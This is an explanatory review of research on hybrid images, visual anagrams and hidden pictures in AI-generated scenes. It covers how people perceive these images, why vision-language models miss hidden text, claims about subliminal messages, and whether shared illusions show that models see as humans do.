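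The reason is that the eye's sensitivity to a pattern depends on its spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles in each degree of the visual field. Stepping back makes a picture cover fewer degrees, so the same cycles crowd closer together. Brady and Oliva (2012), in *Spatial frequency integration during active perception*, showed people hybrid faces 10.9 cm high from distances of 0.5 to 6 metres. At a distance of d centimetres, such a face covers an angle of 2 × arctan(5.45/d). Suppose it contains a coarse pattern with 10 cycles from top to bottom and a fine one with 60:

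| Distance | Angle covered by the face | Coarse pattern (cycles per degree) | Fine pattern (cycles per degree) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 12.4° | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| 3 m | 2.1° | 4.8 | 28.8 |
| 6 m | 1.0° | 9.6 | 57.6 |

(Brady and Oliva print half these angles, apparently because they measured from the middle of the face to its edge.)

People are most sensitive to contrast between roughly 4 and 20 cycles per degree. The fine pattern is within that range when viewed from half a metre, but from 3 metres it is well above the range and the coarse pattern is within it instead.

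Brady and Oliva calculate that the coarse picture in a hybrid stays visible at nearly every distance. From close up, the fine picture masks it, and viewers take the leftover blobs for shadows or noise. To make a good hybrid, designers therefore have to give viewers a reason to ignore the blobs. Oliva and colleagues recommend lining up the two pictures. In one example, the top of a blurred elephant coincides with the horizon of a landscape. They also advise against symmetrical or repetitive shapes in the coarse picture, because people notice those even from close up. The two filters should overlap as little as possible, or the result looks like a mixture of both pictures.

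Oliva and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people glimpsed hybrid scenes. After 30 milliseconds they named the coarse scene, and after 150 milliseconds they named the fine one first. They didn't notice that the picture had two interpretations.

What people see also depends on what they have just seen. Brady and Oliva had eight people judge whether each hybrid looked more like its coarse face or its fine one. When people walked backwards from the screen, they kept seeing the fine face until they were about a metre further away than when they judged from fixed distances. Walking forwards made no significant difference. The same thing happened when 18 other people sat still while the faces shrank or grew, and to a lesser extent with hybrid scenes. But both source pictures were shown next to the hybrid throughout, so these experiments don't show how many people would have found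 the second picture without help.

### Hybrid images from text prompts

Making a hybrid by hand means finding two pictures that happen to line up. Geng, Park and Owens (2024), in *Factorized Diffusion*, get a diffusion model to draw both at once. Their method uses the fact that a picture is the sum of its coarse and fine parts. At each denoising step, the program:

1. estimates the noise in the half-finished picture twice, once for each prompt;
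2. keeps the coarse part of one estimate and the fine part of the other;
3. adds the two parts and takes an ordinary denoising step with the sum.

In symbols, the combined estimate is

ε̃ = f₁(ε₁) + f₂(ε₂)

where ε₁ and ε₂ are the estimates for the two prompts, f₁ blurs an estimate, and f₂ subtracts the blurred version from the original.

Suppose the estimate for "a skull" at one pixel is 0.5 before blurring and 0.3 after, and the estimate for "waterfalls" at the same pixel is 0.9 before blurring and 0.5 after. To make the skull the coarse picture, the program adds the blurred skull estimate, 0.3, to the part of the waterfalls estimate that blurring removes, 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The combined estimate is 0.7.

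A denoising step is a weighted sum of the current picture and the noise estimate. Blurring this sum gives the same result as blurring the picture and the estimate first and then adding them with the same weights, so the coarse part of the new picture depends only on the coarse parts of the old picture and the estimate. Each prompt therefore controls mainly its own part. The separation isn't perfect, because blurring the fine part doesn't remove it completely. The network still processes the whole picture at every step, which lets it draw two subjects that fit together.

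The averaging method for visual anagrams can't hide one picture inside another, because blurring the noisy picture changes the statistics of its noise. Geng and colleagues tried it and didn't get a usable picture. Score distillation produced a decent coarse subject but left out the fine one.

The width of the blur sets the level of detail at which one picture gives way to the other. Geng and colleagues mostly used blurs of 1 to 3 pixels on the 64-pixel version of the picture. *Hybrid images* defines a filter's cut-off as the frequency at which it halves a pattern's strength. By that definition, these blurs have cut-offs of 12 to 4 cycles per picture. A narrower blur leaves more detail to the coarse prompt and makes its subject more prominent.

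Oliva and colleagues had left it as an open problem to combine more than two pictures. Geng and colleagues managed three by blurring twice:

- the fine part is what the first blur removes;
- the middle part is what the second blur removes from the result;
- the coarse part is whatever remains.

These triple hybrids were hard to make, and the researchers chose the prompts and blur widths by hand.

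The same method works for other ways of splitting a picture. For a colour hybrid, the program averages each pixel's red, green and blue values to get a grey part, and treats the rest as colour. A pixel with values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 has a grey part of 0.5 and a colour part of 0.4, 0 and −0.4. One prompt controls the grey part and the other controls the colour part. In one picture, a grey volcano's plumes of lava become a rabbit's ears when the colour is added. Such pictures should also change in dim light, where people see colour poorly. In "motion hybrids", a second subject appears when the picture blurs along a diagonal.

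The program can also take one part from a real photograph and generate only the other. Geng and colleagues used this for the official T-shirt of CVPR 2024, a computer vision conference. They wanted people to see a watercolour of the Seattle skyline up close and the letters "CVPR" from across the hall.

### What 77 people preferred

The supplement to *Factorized Diffusion* describes a test in which 77 crowd workers each saw eight pairs of hybrids in random order. One hybrid in each pair came from Oliva and colleagues, and the other was a new version with the same two subjects, such as a bicycle and a motorcycle. For every pair, the workers had to choose which image showed the first subject more clearly, which showed the second more clearly, and which was of higher quality. For questions about the coarse subject, the researchers shrank the images to make that subject easier to see.

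| Question | Average share choosing the new image | Range across the eight pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine subject clearer | 63.3% | 51.9% to 81.8% |
| Coarse subject clearer | 83.3% | 74.0% to 93.5% |
| Higher quality | 78.9% | 33.8% to 92.2% |

The new images did best on the coarse subject. People were almost evenly split on the fine subject in three of the eight pairs. For one pair, a cat and a woman, they preferred the quality of the older version by about two to one.

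These results show which of two images people preferred, not how often they recognized the hidden picture. The questions told people what to look for, and shrinking the images meant they didn't have to find the right viewing distance. A worker could choose the clearer of two cats without being able to recognize either one if nobody had mentioned a cat. The test also covered only eight pairs, and the older images were proofs of concept made 18 years earlier.

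Typical results are probably much weaker. Geng and colleagues generated 900 hybrids from pairs of ten everyday categories and measured their concealment with CLIP, as they had for visual anagrams. The average score was 0.536, where 0.5 is chance. Colour hybrids averaged only 0.512. They write that the method makes decent images fairly consistently but very good ones more rarely, and that one subject sometimes dominates the image. Flexible subjects such as houseplants or a canyon raise the success rate.

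### Words hidden in street scenes

Most of the hidden pictures that spread online in 2023 were made with a different technique, which uses a control network. This extra network steers a diffusion model toward matching a guide picture while the model draws whatever the text prompt describes. According to Know Your Meme's *Hidden Imagery In AI Art*, a group called Monster Labs released one for decorative QR codes on 26 June 2023. A QR code needs light and dark areas in the right places, but the dark areas can be parts of the scene, such as a doorway or a coat.

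Users then found that the network also worked with other black-and-white patterns, as Apolinário Passos of the AI company Hugging Face explained to Motherboard. In July, someone posted a tutorial with "New York" hidden in several scenes. In September, a picture of a rainy street where people's dark clothes spelled "OBEY" got 3.5 million views on X.

In this method, the user supplies the exact shape of the hidden picture, and the generator arranges a scene around it. This gives the user more control than *Factorized Diffusion*, where the user describes both subjects in text and the model decides what they look like. But the hidden picture has to be a simple pattern of light and dark, and the method needs a specially trained network.

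### Legible or well hidden?

A user of the control network can set how strongly the scene must follow the template. If the setting is too weak, people can't find the hidden word, and if it is too strong, they read the word at once and the scene looks odd. For *SemVink*, Li, Cai and Wang (2025) made 112 such pictures and found that the usable strengths were between 1.2 and 1.4. Below that range, people couldn't see the hidden content, and above it, the scenes had unnatural artifacts. The range seems to be based on their own judgement of the pictures. A better way to measure this trade-off would be to follow the makers of the 2010 camouflage program, who counted how many people found the hidden animal at each difficulty setting.

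In *PTDiffusion*, Gao, Yang and Liu (2025) looked for a less rigid way to combine a hidden picture with a scene. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks fall). Phase largely determines a picture's layout, because edges appear where the peaks of many waves line up. Their program therefore uses only the phase of the hidden picture.

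It first runs the diffusion model backwards to turn the hidden picture into noise. Then it denoises two pictures side by side over 100 steps, one that rebuilds the hidden picture and one that follows the text prompt. After each early step, it mixes their phases:

new phase = b × (phase of hidden picture) + (1 − b) × (phase of scene)

The scene keeps its own magnitudes. For the first 40 steps b is 1, so the scene takes on the hidden picture's phase completely. Over the next 20 steps b falls to 0, reaching 0.5 after only 5 steps. The last 40 steps are unconstrained, which lets the model draw natural details. Without these unconstrained steps, or without the gradual fading, the hidden picture came through too strongly.

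The user can make the hidden picture easier to see by borrowing the phase from a later, clearer stage of its reconstruction, or harder to see by borrowing it from an earlier, noisier one. Going from the weakest setting tested to the strongest raised a score for structural similarity to the hidden picture from 0.880 to 0.926. The score for how well the scene matched its prompt fell from 0.309 to 0.293, which Gao and colleagues consider a minor loss. Both scores come from neural networks, so they don't show at which setting people start to find the hidden picture.

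Sixteen people rated the results from 1 to 10 for how naturally the two pictures blended and how well balanced they were. On average, they rated PTDiffusion well above six other methods. One of the six was a control network, but the reported comparison used one guided by depth maps, not the QR-code network behind the pictures that spread online, so it remains unclear whether PTDiffusion or the QR-code network hides pictures better. Another measure gives higher scores to finished images that differ from the hidden picture, so a scene that left the hidden picture out could also score well.

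### Why AI models miss what people see by squinting

Li and colleagues built their 112 pictures to test vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Half hide words and half hide objects. Eleven models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found between 0% and 5.4% of the hidden content when asked directly. Telling them what to look for raised the best score to only 10.7%. But when the researchers shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels, the models' scores rose to between 91% and 100%.

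That remedy has not worked well, though it looked easy. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When MLLMs miss what humans read*, collected 1,076 pictures with hidden writing, most of them profile photos, from a working content-moderation system. They scored each transcription of the writing from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched the correct text. Six people who read all the pictures scored 98.6.

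| Model | Original picture | Shrunk to an eighth | Shrunk to 40 by 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 27.9 | 44.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.4 | 34.4 | 66.9 |

Shrinking the pictures helped two of these models a lot and the other two little or not at all. Peng and colleagues repeated the test from *SemVink* with these four models, and none got more than 34% right on the shrunken pictures, compared with 91% to 100% in *SemVink*. The two groups used different models and may have scored answers differently, so the cause of the gap isn't clear.

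Further experiments on a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, suggest that fine texture masks the coarse picture for the model, much as it does for a person standing close to a hybrid. Blurring the pictures without shrinking them raised the model's score from 26.4 to 39.3. When the researchers limited how much image data the model received, a stronger blur raised the score from 29.2 to 67.0. Changing only the contrast helped much less.

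The researchers then trained this model to read the original pictures. During training, a frozen copy of the model received the original picture, a shrunken version and the correct text. The model being trained received only the original and learned to match the copy's predictions for each next piece of text. Its score rose from 26.5 to 88.6. Training only the part that processes images gave a score of 71.1, while training only the language part gave 29.3, so most of the problem seems to lie in how the model encodes the picture. The skill carried over only partly to the pictures from *SemVink*, where the trained model got 44.6% right.

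Automated moderation can also miss offensive content hidden in generated pictures, as *Hate in Plain Sight* (2025) found.

### Are these pictures subliminal messages?

The user who posted the "OBEY" picture on Reddit called it a "subliminal advertisement", and others predicted that companies would use the technique to plant suggestions. Passos called this "a bit sensationalist" and expected openly playful advertisements that people would look at twice and talk about.

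A subliminal message is one that people don't consciously perceive. The popular hidden pictures don't fit this description, because the fun is in finding the word, and their captions often told viewers to step back until they saw it. Someone might still scroll past such a picture without noticing the word. The experiments with briefly flashed hybrids show that people can completely overlook a second picture, but not that the overlooked picture changed what anyone wanted or did.

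Most of the evidence on subliminal persuasion comes from words or logos that appear for an instant. The idea became famous in 1957, when the market researcher James Vicary claimed that flashing messages in a cinema had raised sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola. Vicary later admitted to making up the data, as *Who does Red Bull give wings to?* recounts. (A later review, *Subliminal Priming*, still presents Vicary's sales figures as real results.)

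More careful experiments have found small effects under particular conditions. In one, flashing the name "Lipton Ice" made people more likely to choose that drink, but only if they were already thirsty. *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos* describes this experiment and adds that it is hard to prove that participants didn't see the message. A meta-analysis cited in *Who does Red Bull give wings to?* found an average correlation of about 0.06, which would account for roughly 0.4% of the variation in people's responses.

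A hidden picture might influence viewers' choices more than a flashed word does, because it can stay on the screen for as long as somebody looks, or less, because the scene around it masks it. None of the studies of hidden pictures described here measured viewers' choices afterwards. A direct test would show one group a scene with a hidden logo and another group the same scene without it, exclude everyone who noticed the logo, and compare what the rest chose.

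The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. The law firm Wiggin reports that the European Commission's guidelines list hidden "embedded images" as one of these techniques because the brain may still process them. The guidelines are not binding, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*, but a separate EU directive on audiovisual media already bans subliminal techniques in advertising.

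## Do people see both subjects in a visual anagram?

People can recognize both subjects in carefully chosen visual anagrams, and experiments suggest that they often do so without a hint. It's much less certain how often they would recognize both in an anagram straight from the generator, because most of the evidence comes from psychologists who kept only the clearest ones for studying vision.

### Why a CLIP score doesn't settle it

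The makers of anagram generators mostly compare them by CLIP score. But CLIP receives the prompts along with the picture, so a high score doesn't show whether a viewer could work out the subject from the picture alone. Suppose a vague blob looks slightly more like a dog when upright and slightly more like a boot when on its side. CLIP could match each prompt to the right orientation, while a person who hadn't read the prompts might see neither. The crowd study of hybrid images had a similar weakness, because its questions named the subjects.

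Patches of fur might also raise the score for "dog" even if they don't add up to a dog that anyone would recognize.

### Large things and small things

The psychologists Tal Boger and Chaz Firestone used anagrams to study whether people automatically register the real-world size of objects in pictures. Ordinary pictures of elephants and rabbits also differ in shape and texture, so it's hard to tell which difference people are responding to. An anagram that shows a rabbit in one orientation and an elephant in another uses the same pixels for both.

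They published the work in *Current Biology* in 2025. A conference summary, *Controlling for everything* (Firestone and Boger, 2025), describes six experiments, two for each of three tasks.

In one task, people saw two pictures and judged which was larger on the screen, ignoring what the pictures showed. They answered faster when the larger picture also showed the thing that is larger in real life. For example, if the rabbit-elephant anagram appears beside a smaller picture of a horse, people should answer faster when the anagram is turned to show the elephant than when it shows the rabbit, even though its size on the screen is the same.

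Another task measured how large people like pictures to be. People chose to see an anagram at a larger size when it showed the subject that is larger in real life, as they do with ordinary pictures.

The remaining task was visual search, in which people look for a target among other pictures. Earlier studies had found that this is easier when the target's real-world size differs from that of the things around it. This advantage didn't appear with anagrams. In the earlier studies, it may have come from differences in shape and texture between ordinary pictures of large and small things. Alternatively, people might not have recognized the anagrams quickly enough, but a later set of anagrams did produce an advantage in visual search.

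### Turning a picture changes more than its subject

Davis (2026), in *Centre-of-Mass Confounds Contribute to Familiar Size Stroop Effects*, noticed that turning any of the anagrams in the size-judgement task to show the larger subject also raised the picture's centre of mass. Other researchers have reported that shapes with a higher centre of mass look larger, so people might have answered faster without recognizing the subject.

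To test this, Davis made silhouettes with roughly the same outlines as four of the five anagrams. Thirty-one people judged which of two silhouettes was larger, and answered about 9 milliseconds faster when the larger one had the higher centre of mass. The difference in Boger and Firestone's first experiment was 21 milliseconds. People often thought the silhouettes resembled something, but the effect remained when Davis removed the trials whose results this could explain.

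Davis concludes that the centre of mass contributed to the original result but can't currently account for most of it. Its share could be larger than it appears from the raw times, because Davis's participants answered faster overall. Relative to how much individuals varied, the effect was bigger with silhouettes than in the original experiment. Davis tested only this task, so it's unclear whether the centre of mass also affected how large people wanted the pictures to be.

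Davis left out the fifth anagram, a lorry that turns into a lighter, because members of the lab didn't readily recognize the lighter. The check was informal, but it suggests that even anagrams chosen for an experiment can contain a subject that some people miss.

### Animals that turn into objects

In their next study, reported in *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images*, Boger and Firestone (2026) used anagrams that show an animal in one orientation and an object in another. The six pairs were dog and boot, duck and airplane, elephant and sofa, sheep and car, rabbit and shoes, and horse and boat.

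Two experiments tested memory. People saw five pictures for one second and then, after a three-second gap, saw them again with one replaced. They had to click on the new one. A rabbit might be replaced by a dog or a boot, which were the same image at different angles. People were more accurate when an animal replaced an object or an object replaced an animal.

In four visual search experiments, people saw a target for one second, then a group of pictures. In two of the experiments, they had to find the target among six pictures, and in the other two, they had to say whether it was among five. They were faster when the display had an animal among objects or an object among animals than when all the pictures were of the same kind.

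Each task had two experiments, only one of which began with a labelling phase, where participants matched all the anagrams to their names. After exclusions, each experiment had between 28 and 30 participants.

| Task | Measure | With labelling | Without labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot the changed picture | Gain in accuracy when the change crosses between animal and object | 3.7 points | 4.7 points |
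| Find the target among six pictures | Time saved in mixed displays | 108 ms | 124 ms |
| Say whether the target is among five pictures | Time saved in mixed displays | 94 ms | 79 ms |

### Recognition without prompting

The effects were about as large without the labelling phase, so they don't depend on telling people what the pictures show. People also didn't need to recognize anything to do the tasks, since they could have remembered or found a picture by its shape alone. Many participants therefore seem to have recognized, without prompting, whether a picture showed an animal or an object.

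However, this doesn't show that they recognized the intended subject. Someone who mistook the dog for a bear would have shown the same effect, and the participants who skipped the labelling phase never had to name what they saw. The averages could also hide differences between the pictures. There could be a clear overall advantage even if everyone recognized four pairs and nobody recognized two others.

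The participants also saw each picture many times, which gave them a chance to work out what it showed. At a reviewer's suggestion, Boger and Firestone looked separately at the first ten trials of each type. In both search experiments without labelling, people were already faster in mixed displays. In the memory experiment without labelling, the advantage appeared only in later trials, as would be expected if people needed time to make sense of the pictures. But ten trials per person is very little data, and Boger and Firestone point out that the change over time would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made.

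### Silhouettes, words and the reviewers' doubts

Turning a picture can make a wide shape tall, and people might use that difference in a search. In a seventh experiment, 145 people searched for anagrams in half the trials and for silhouettes of them in the other half. Each silhouette was a blob with the outline a rubber band would make stretched around the picture. People searched mixed displays 76 milliseconds faster with the anagrams but only 2 milliseconds faster with the silhouettes, which was indistinguishable from zero. *Perceiving animacy in otherwise-identical images* (Boger and Firestone, 2026), a conference summary of the project, reports that the effects also disappeared with blurred and pixelated versions.

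An eighth experiment replaced the pictures with words such as "dog" and "boot" in half of the trials. The 30 participants were 114 milliseconds faster in mixed displays of pictures, but no faster in mixed displays of words. The effect therefore seems to require seeing the dog, because knowing that a dog is an animal isn't enough to produce it.

Boger and Firestone added the word experiment after a reviewer asked whether words would give the same result. eLife had published the first version of the paper, with its reviews, in June 2026. The editors called the evidence solid but wrote that the central claim "should be tempered" because other cues might explain the effects. One reviewer pointed out that turning a picture changes how its parts are arranged in front of the eye, and that some arrangements may be typical of animals. Another gave the example of a square, which becomes a diamond when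 it stands on one corner.

Boger and Firestone replied that turning a picture doesn't alter its shape or curvature. In the memory task, replacing a rabbit with a dog changes the display's average brightness, size and curvature by exactly as much as replacing it with a boot. They explained this in the revised paper, and the editors' new assessment called the evidence convincing.

The reply about shape doesn't fully answer the example of the square, because a square and a diamond also have the same shape but look different. The silhouettes help, but they can't rule out every cue that depends on orientation, because they fill in the gaps between an animal's legs and remove everything inside the outline. The blurred and pixelated pictures partly address this problem, since they would normally keep some of the layout inside the outline.

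Boger and Firestone also accept the reviewers' point that people may be responding to the difference between natural and manufactured things, since the six animals they used are all natural and the six objects are all manufactured. They suggest testing rocks and lakes, which are natural but not alive. This distinction matters for theories of vision, but less for judging anagrams, because people would have to recognize something about the subject in either case.

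### Six pairs from several thousand images

Boger and Firestone made the pictures by combining every animal on one list with every object on another, at three different rotations, which gave several thousand images. Before running any experiments, they searched these for anagrams that were clearly identifiable as both subjects, and ended up with the six pairs. That is one image in 500 if "several thousand" means 3,000.

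That fraction doesn't show how often the generator succeeds, because the experiments needed only a handful of pictures, each with different subjects, and the researchers may have passed over hundreds of good anagrams. They don't report how many of the images were recognizable both ways. Many of the subjects may also have been poorly matched, so a user who chose prompts carefully might do much better.

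The selection shows that a large enough batch contains at least a few anagrams clear enough for experiments, but the results for memory and search apply to those few, not to typical output. To measure how often the method produces clear anagrams, researchers could show people randomly chosen anagrams, with each person seeing only one orientation of each, and ask them to type what they see.

### Seventy-two pairs of animals

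The closest thing to such a test comes from a computer vision study. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) studied whether models recognize objects by their overall shape or by local details such as fur. They made each anagram from 16 square pieces that form one animal in one arrangement and a different animal in another. The pieces are identical in both pictures, so a viewer has to use the arrangement to tell a wolf from an elephant.

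The 72 pairs of pictures showed nine kinds of animal. A viewer got credit for a pair only by identifying both animals. Someone guessing at random would be right about each picture one time in nine, and about both pictures in a pair one time in 81, or 1.2% of the time.

People saw each of the 144 pictures for 750 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then chose from nine icons. Doshi and colleagues show the human score as a line on a chart without giving the number, but they write that the best of the 86 models they tested approached it. Since at least two models scored 77.8%, people probably identified both animals in more than three quarters of the pairs.

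That would be a high success rate, and it may be close to the share of all generated anagrams that work. Nine animals can be paired in 72 ways if the order counts, so the collection seems to contain one anagram for each pair. But the researchers don't report whether they picked out good examples. Choosing from icons was also easier than naming an animal without help, because a person who saw only something with long ears could choose the rabbit.

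The models varied far more on the anagrams than on ordinary photographs:

| Model | How it learned | Both animals correct | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | By matching pictures to text | 77.8% | 75.0% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | From pictures without labels | 61.1% | 84.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | From labelled photographs | 23.6% | 76.4% |
| BagNet-33 | From labelled photographs, using only small areas at a time | 5.5% | 61.3% |

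BagNet-33, which can't combine information from distant parts of a picture, did little better than chance. Experiments on DINOv2, which divides a picture into small patches that exchange information, also suggest that long-range connections matter. Its score dropped sharply when Doshi and colleagues limited each patch in the middle layers to exchanges with its near neighbours, but hardly changed when they allowed only exchanges with more distant patches. In a follow-up, *When Models See Wholes* (2026), Doshi, Fel and colleagues report that the successful models also retain information about where each part is until late in their processing.

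Robust training made networks much better at finding changes that alter which animal people report, but it didn't make them better at identifying both animals in a visual anagram. This was true even though robustified networks relied more on shape relative to texture than ordinary ones did. The reason may be that a network can ignore faint textures and still recognize an animal from a single part, such as an ear.

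Doshi and colleagues later tested all the models on a larger set of 1,440 pairs, and the scores correlated almost perfectly (0.99) with those from the original 72. The ranking of the models therefore doesn't depend on those particular 72 pairs, though the researchers report no human results for the larger set.

SigLIP is closely related to CLIP, so its high score somewhat supports using such networks to judge anagrams. However, a model and a person could each identify 56 of the 72 pairs but fail on different ones. Before replacing human viewers with a CLIP score, researchers would need to show that the score predicts *which* anagrams people recognize.

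## Does a successful illusion show that the model sees as people do?

A working illusion shows that people and the model go wrong on the same image, but it's much weaker evidence that they go wrong for the same reason. Many researchers who search models for illusions are mainly interested in human vision, and they treat a working illusion as evidence that the model resembles it. Tests that look for differences between models and people have found large ones, even in models that match people well on ordinary pictures.

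### Two claims about shared failures

Sinapayen and Watanabe make the bolder claim. Most image-recognition models make mistakes that look absurd to people, which suggests that they work differently. If a model fails where people fail, the two may also work in the same way. Their procedure for testing this has four steps:

1. Record a failure in people, or in another biological system.
2. Show that a model fails on the same input, and stops failing when a change to the input stops people from failing.
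3. Find new failures in the model that nobody has recorded in people.
4. Check whether people fail in these new cases too.

The earlier work on PredNet covered the first two steps, because the network predicted rotation in Rotating Snakes but not in a version with rearranged colours. EIGen was meant to cover the other two. Sinapayen and Watanabe conclude that predictive coding is a major cause of illusory motion. On their account, the brain has learned that certain patterns usually accompany movement. When a still picture contains one of these patterns, the brain predicts motion, and the prediction suppresses the signal from the eyes. Flies, fish, cats and lions also react to these pictures, which would make sense if animal brains generally predict what comes next, but Sinapayen and Watanabe concede that the mechanisms could differ between species.

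They say that a model that passes all four steps is more likely to share basic functions with people than to resemble them only superficially. They also accept that PredNet doesn't fully match human perception.

Gomez-Villa and colleagues set two requirements for a good vision model: it should respond to known illusions as people do, and new illusions found by searching with it should work on people. They don't argue that a model meeting both requirements must work like the brain. They propose using generated illusions to measure how far a model is from human perception and to adjust its settings to reduce the gap. Two models could do well on this measure and still work quite differently.

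### The same error from different causes

Their own experiment may be an example. People saw the predicted illusion about 70% of the time whether the images came from the filter model ODOG or the photo-repair network RestoreNet. The result therefore can't show that the brain uses ODOG's filters or that it repairs images as RestoreNet does. At most, it is evidence that the brain does something both models do, such as comparing each patch with its surroundings.

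Colour vision provides a similar case. In a hue-cancellation experiment, a person removes one tint from a light by adding another, such as by adding green until no red remains. *Artificial psychophysics questions classical hue cancellation experiments* reports that artificial networks gave human-like results in this task even though they represented colour very differently from humans.

A model can give the human answer because it recognizes a famous picture. *Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes tests with pictures that look like classic illusions but contain no trick. In one, a curve that looks longer than another really is longer. People easily recognize that such pictures aren't illusions, but GPT-4o and another vision-language model of that period got about half of them wrong. A model that calls every such pair equal will be right about the genuine illusions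 without having perceived anything.

Kirubeswaran and Storrs looked for differences of this kind inside PredNet. Recordings from animals suggest that neurons respond sooner to some parts of Rotating Snakes than to others, but PredNet's internal units showed no simple delays like these. The motion PredNet predicted in gradients seemed to depend on contrast, whereas the motion people see in them depends mostly on brightness.

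Another of their tests partly supported PredNet. They cut Rotating Snakes into pairs of neighbouring bars, such as black beside blue. If the illusion came only from delays in processing brightness or contrast, some pairs should seem to move against the overall rotation. In an earlier experiment, however, people had seen every pair move the same way. PredNet predicted clear motion for three of the four colour pairs and two of the four grey ones, always in the direction that people see. But retrained copies of the network gave conflicting predictions for the full illusion, so Kirubeswaran and Storrs concluded that predictive coding doesn't reliably produce human-like illusory motion.

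They also point out that predictive coding can be compatible with explanations based on motion detectors. The brain may have developed those detectors because it needs to predict. In that case, an illusion that works on people might support both explanations.

### What failed images should count for

A hand-built objective can make a poor model look good, as EIGen's scoring rule and ring layout may have done for PredNet.

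Changing the scoring rule to get better illusions can hide a model's failures. PredNet predicted motion in some pictures that looked still to people, so Sinapayen and Watanabe changed the rule. That was sensible for making better illusions, but each of those pictures counts against the idea that PredNet sees as people do.

Suppose, for example, that a picture from the search would work on people 80% of the time if the model shared their mechanism, and 40% of the time if it didn't. Each success then favours a shared mechanism by 2 to 1 (0.8 against 0.4), and each failure counts against it by 3 to 1 (0.6 against 0.2). Three successes favour a shared mechanism by 8 to 1. Two failures would change those odds to 8 to 9, slightly against, so a researcher who reported only the successes would be presenting weak evidence against a shared mechanism as strong evidence for it.

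### Two models that fit the same results

Reporting every result still may not settle which of two models is right. For example, Model A of the grey-squares illusion might compare each square with the whole half of the picture around it, while Model B compares each square only with a thin border around it.

| Background | Model A predicts | Model B predicts | People see |
|---|---|---|---|
| White on the left, black on the right | Right square lighter | Right square lighter | Right square lighter |
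| Bright sky on the left, dark forest on the right | Right square lighter | Right square lighter | Right square lighter |
| Even grey | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| White on the left, black on the right, with the same grey border around each square | Right square lighter | No difference | Not tested |
| Both halves equally bright on average, with a white border around the left square and a black one around the right | No difference | Right square lighter | Not tested |

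If researchers searched Model A for illusions and tested the first three images, its predictions would all be correct, but so would Model B's. Only the last two images can distinguish the models. The search would never produce the fifth image, because Model A predicts no illusion there. It could produce the fourth, but its objective doesn't favor that image over the first.

### Maximum differentiation

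Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, proposed a way to generate the missing images. Their program adjusts an image to raise one model's response as far as possible while holding the other model's response fixed. It then lowers the first model's response as far as possible under the same constraint. The two resulting images differ greatly for the first model and not at all for the second. The program also makes a pair with the models' roles reversed. The better model is the one whose responses differ for the pair that people can tell apart more easily.

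A common example, which also appears in plenoptic's *MAD Competition Usage*, compares two measures of how much a picture has changed. One is the mean squared error, the average of the squared changes to the pixels. In a four-pixel picture, making every pixel 10 steps lighter gives an error of (4 × 10²)/4 = 100. Making one pixel 20 steps lighter gives 20²/4, which is also 100. The other measure, structural similarity, compares patterns of light and dark, so it can give the two changes different scores.

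The program starts with a distorted picture and searches for the versions with the highest and lowest structural similarity, while keeping the squared error the same. If one version looks far worse to people, structural similarity has captured a visible difference that squared error misses.

Maximum differentiation needs few judgements. *Derivatives and inverse of cascaded linear+nonlinear neural models* notes that it reduces the choice between models to a single visual experiment, while conventional comparisons rely on thousands of individual measurements. Wang and Simoncelli (2005) had only five participants in an early demonstration and still planned a full experiment with more pictures. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) adapts the idea to image classifiers. It searches a large collection of unlabelled pictures for those on which the classifiers disagree most, instead of altering an image.

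Gomez-Villa and colleagues explain that applying the method to illusions would mean searching for backgrounds that make the squares differ as much as possible for one model while keeping the difference constant for the other, as in the fourth row of the table. They didn't do this in their experiment, but they say a more conclusive comparison of two models would require it.

### Images that models disagree about

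Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, applied a similar idea to object recognition. They searched for images that one model confidently puts in one category and another model confidently puts in a different one. For a 7 according to model A and a 3 according to model B, the score is the smallest of four numbers:

score = min{ A(7), 1 − A(3), B(3), 1 − B(7) }

Here A(7) is the probability that the image contains a 7, according to model A, and so on. The models rate each digit separately, so the probabilities needn't add up to 1. If A gives 0.9 to "7" and 0.1 to "3", while B gives 0.8 to "3" and 0.3 to "7", the four numbers are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The score is 0.7, just short of the 0.75 that Golan and colleagues required.

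Wei and colleagues later used nearly the same objective to generate ambiguous digits, but with a diffusion model to keep the results looking like handwriting. Golan and colleagues started from random noise and didn't require the images to look like handwriting, so their search could reveal how strange an image could be and still be recognized by a model. The two models classify such an image differently, so people's answer is always evidence against at least one of them.

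The researchers compared nine models that recognize handwritten digits. Thirty people each judged 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits, rating how likely it was that each of the ten digits was present. When the search used two ordinary classifiers, the images usually looked meaningless to people, although the classifiers confidently detected different digits in them. One classifier made this mistake even though it had also trained on pictures without digits.

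A generative model called ABS best predicted people's ratings. It learns what each digit tends to look like and works out which digit best explains the image, much as the Bayesian model of the coloured erasers does with scenes. When the search produced images that ABS and an ordinary classifier classified differently, people almost always recognized the digit that ABS had detected. But on ordinary digits alone, ABS predicted people's ratings less well than the ordinary classifiers did.

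A second experiment used seven models, 60 people and small photographs of ten kinds of object. A hybrid network, which learned both to classify images and to estimate how typical they are, did best overall. Two robustified networks came next, and their results on the controversial images alone did not differ significantly from the hybrid's. A conventional classifier did best on ordinary photographs.

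In both experiments, the average of the other participants' ratings predicted a person's ratings better than any model did. The change in the models' ranking is another sign that agreement with people on ordinary pictures isn't enough to pick a model for a search.

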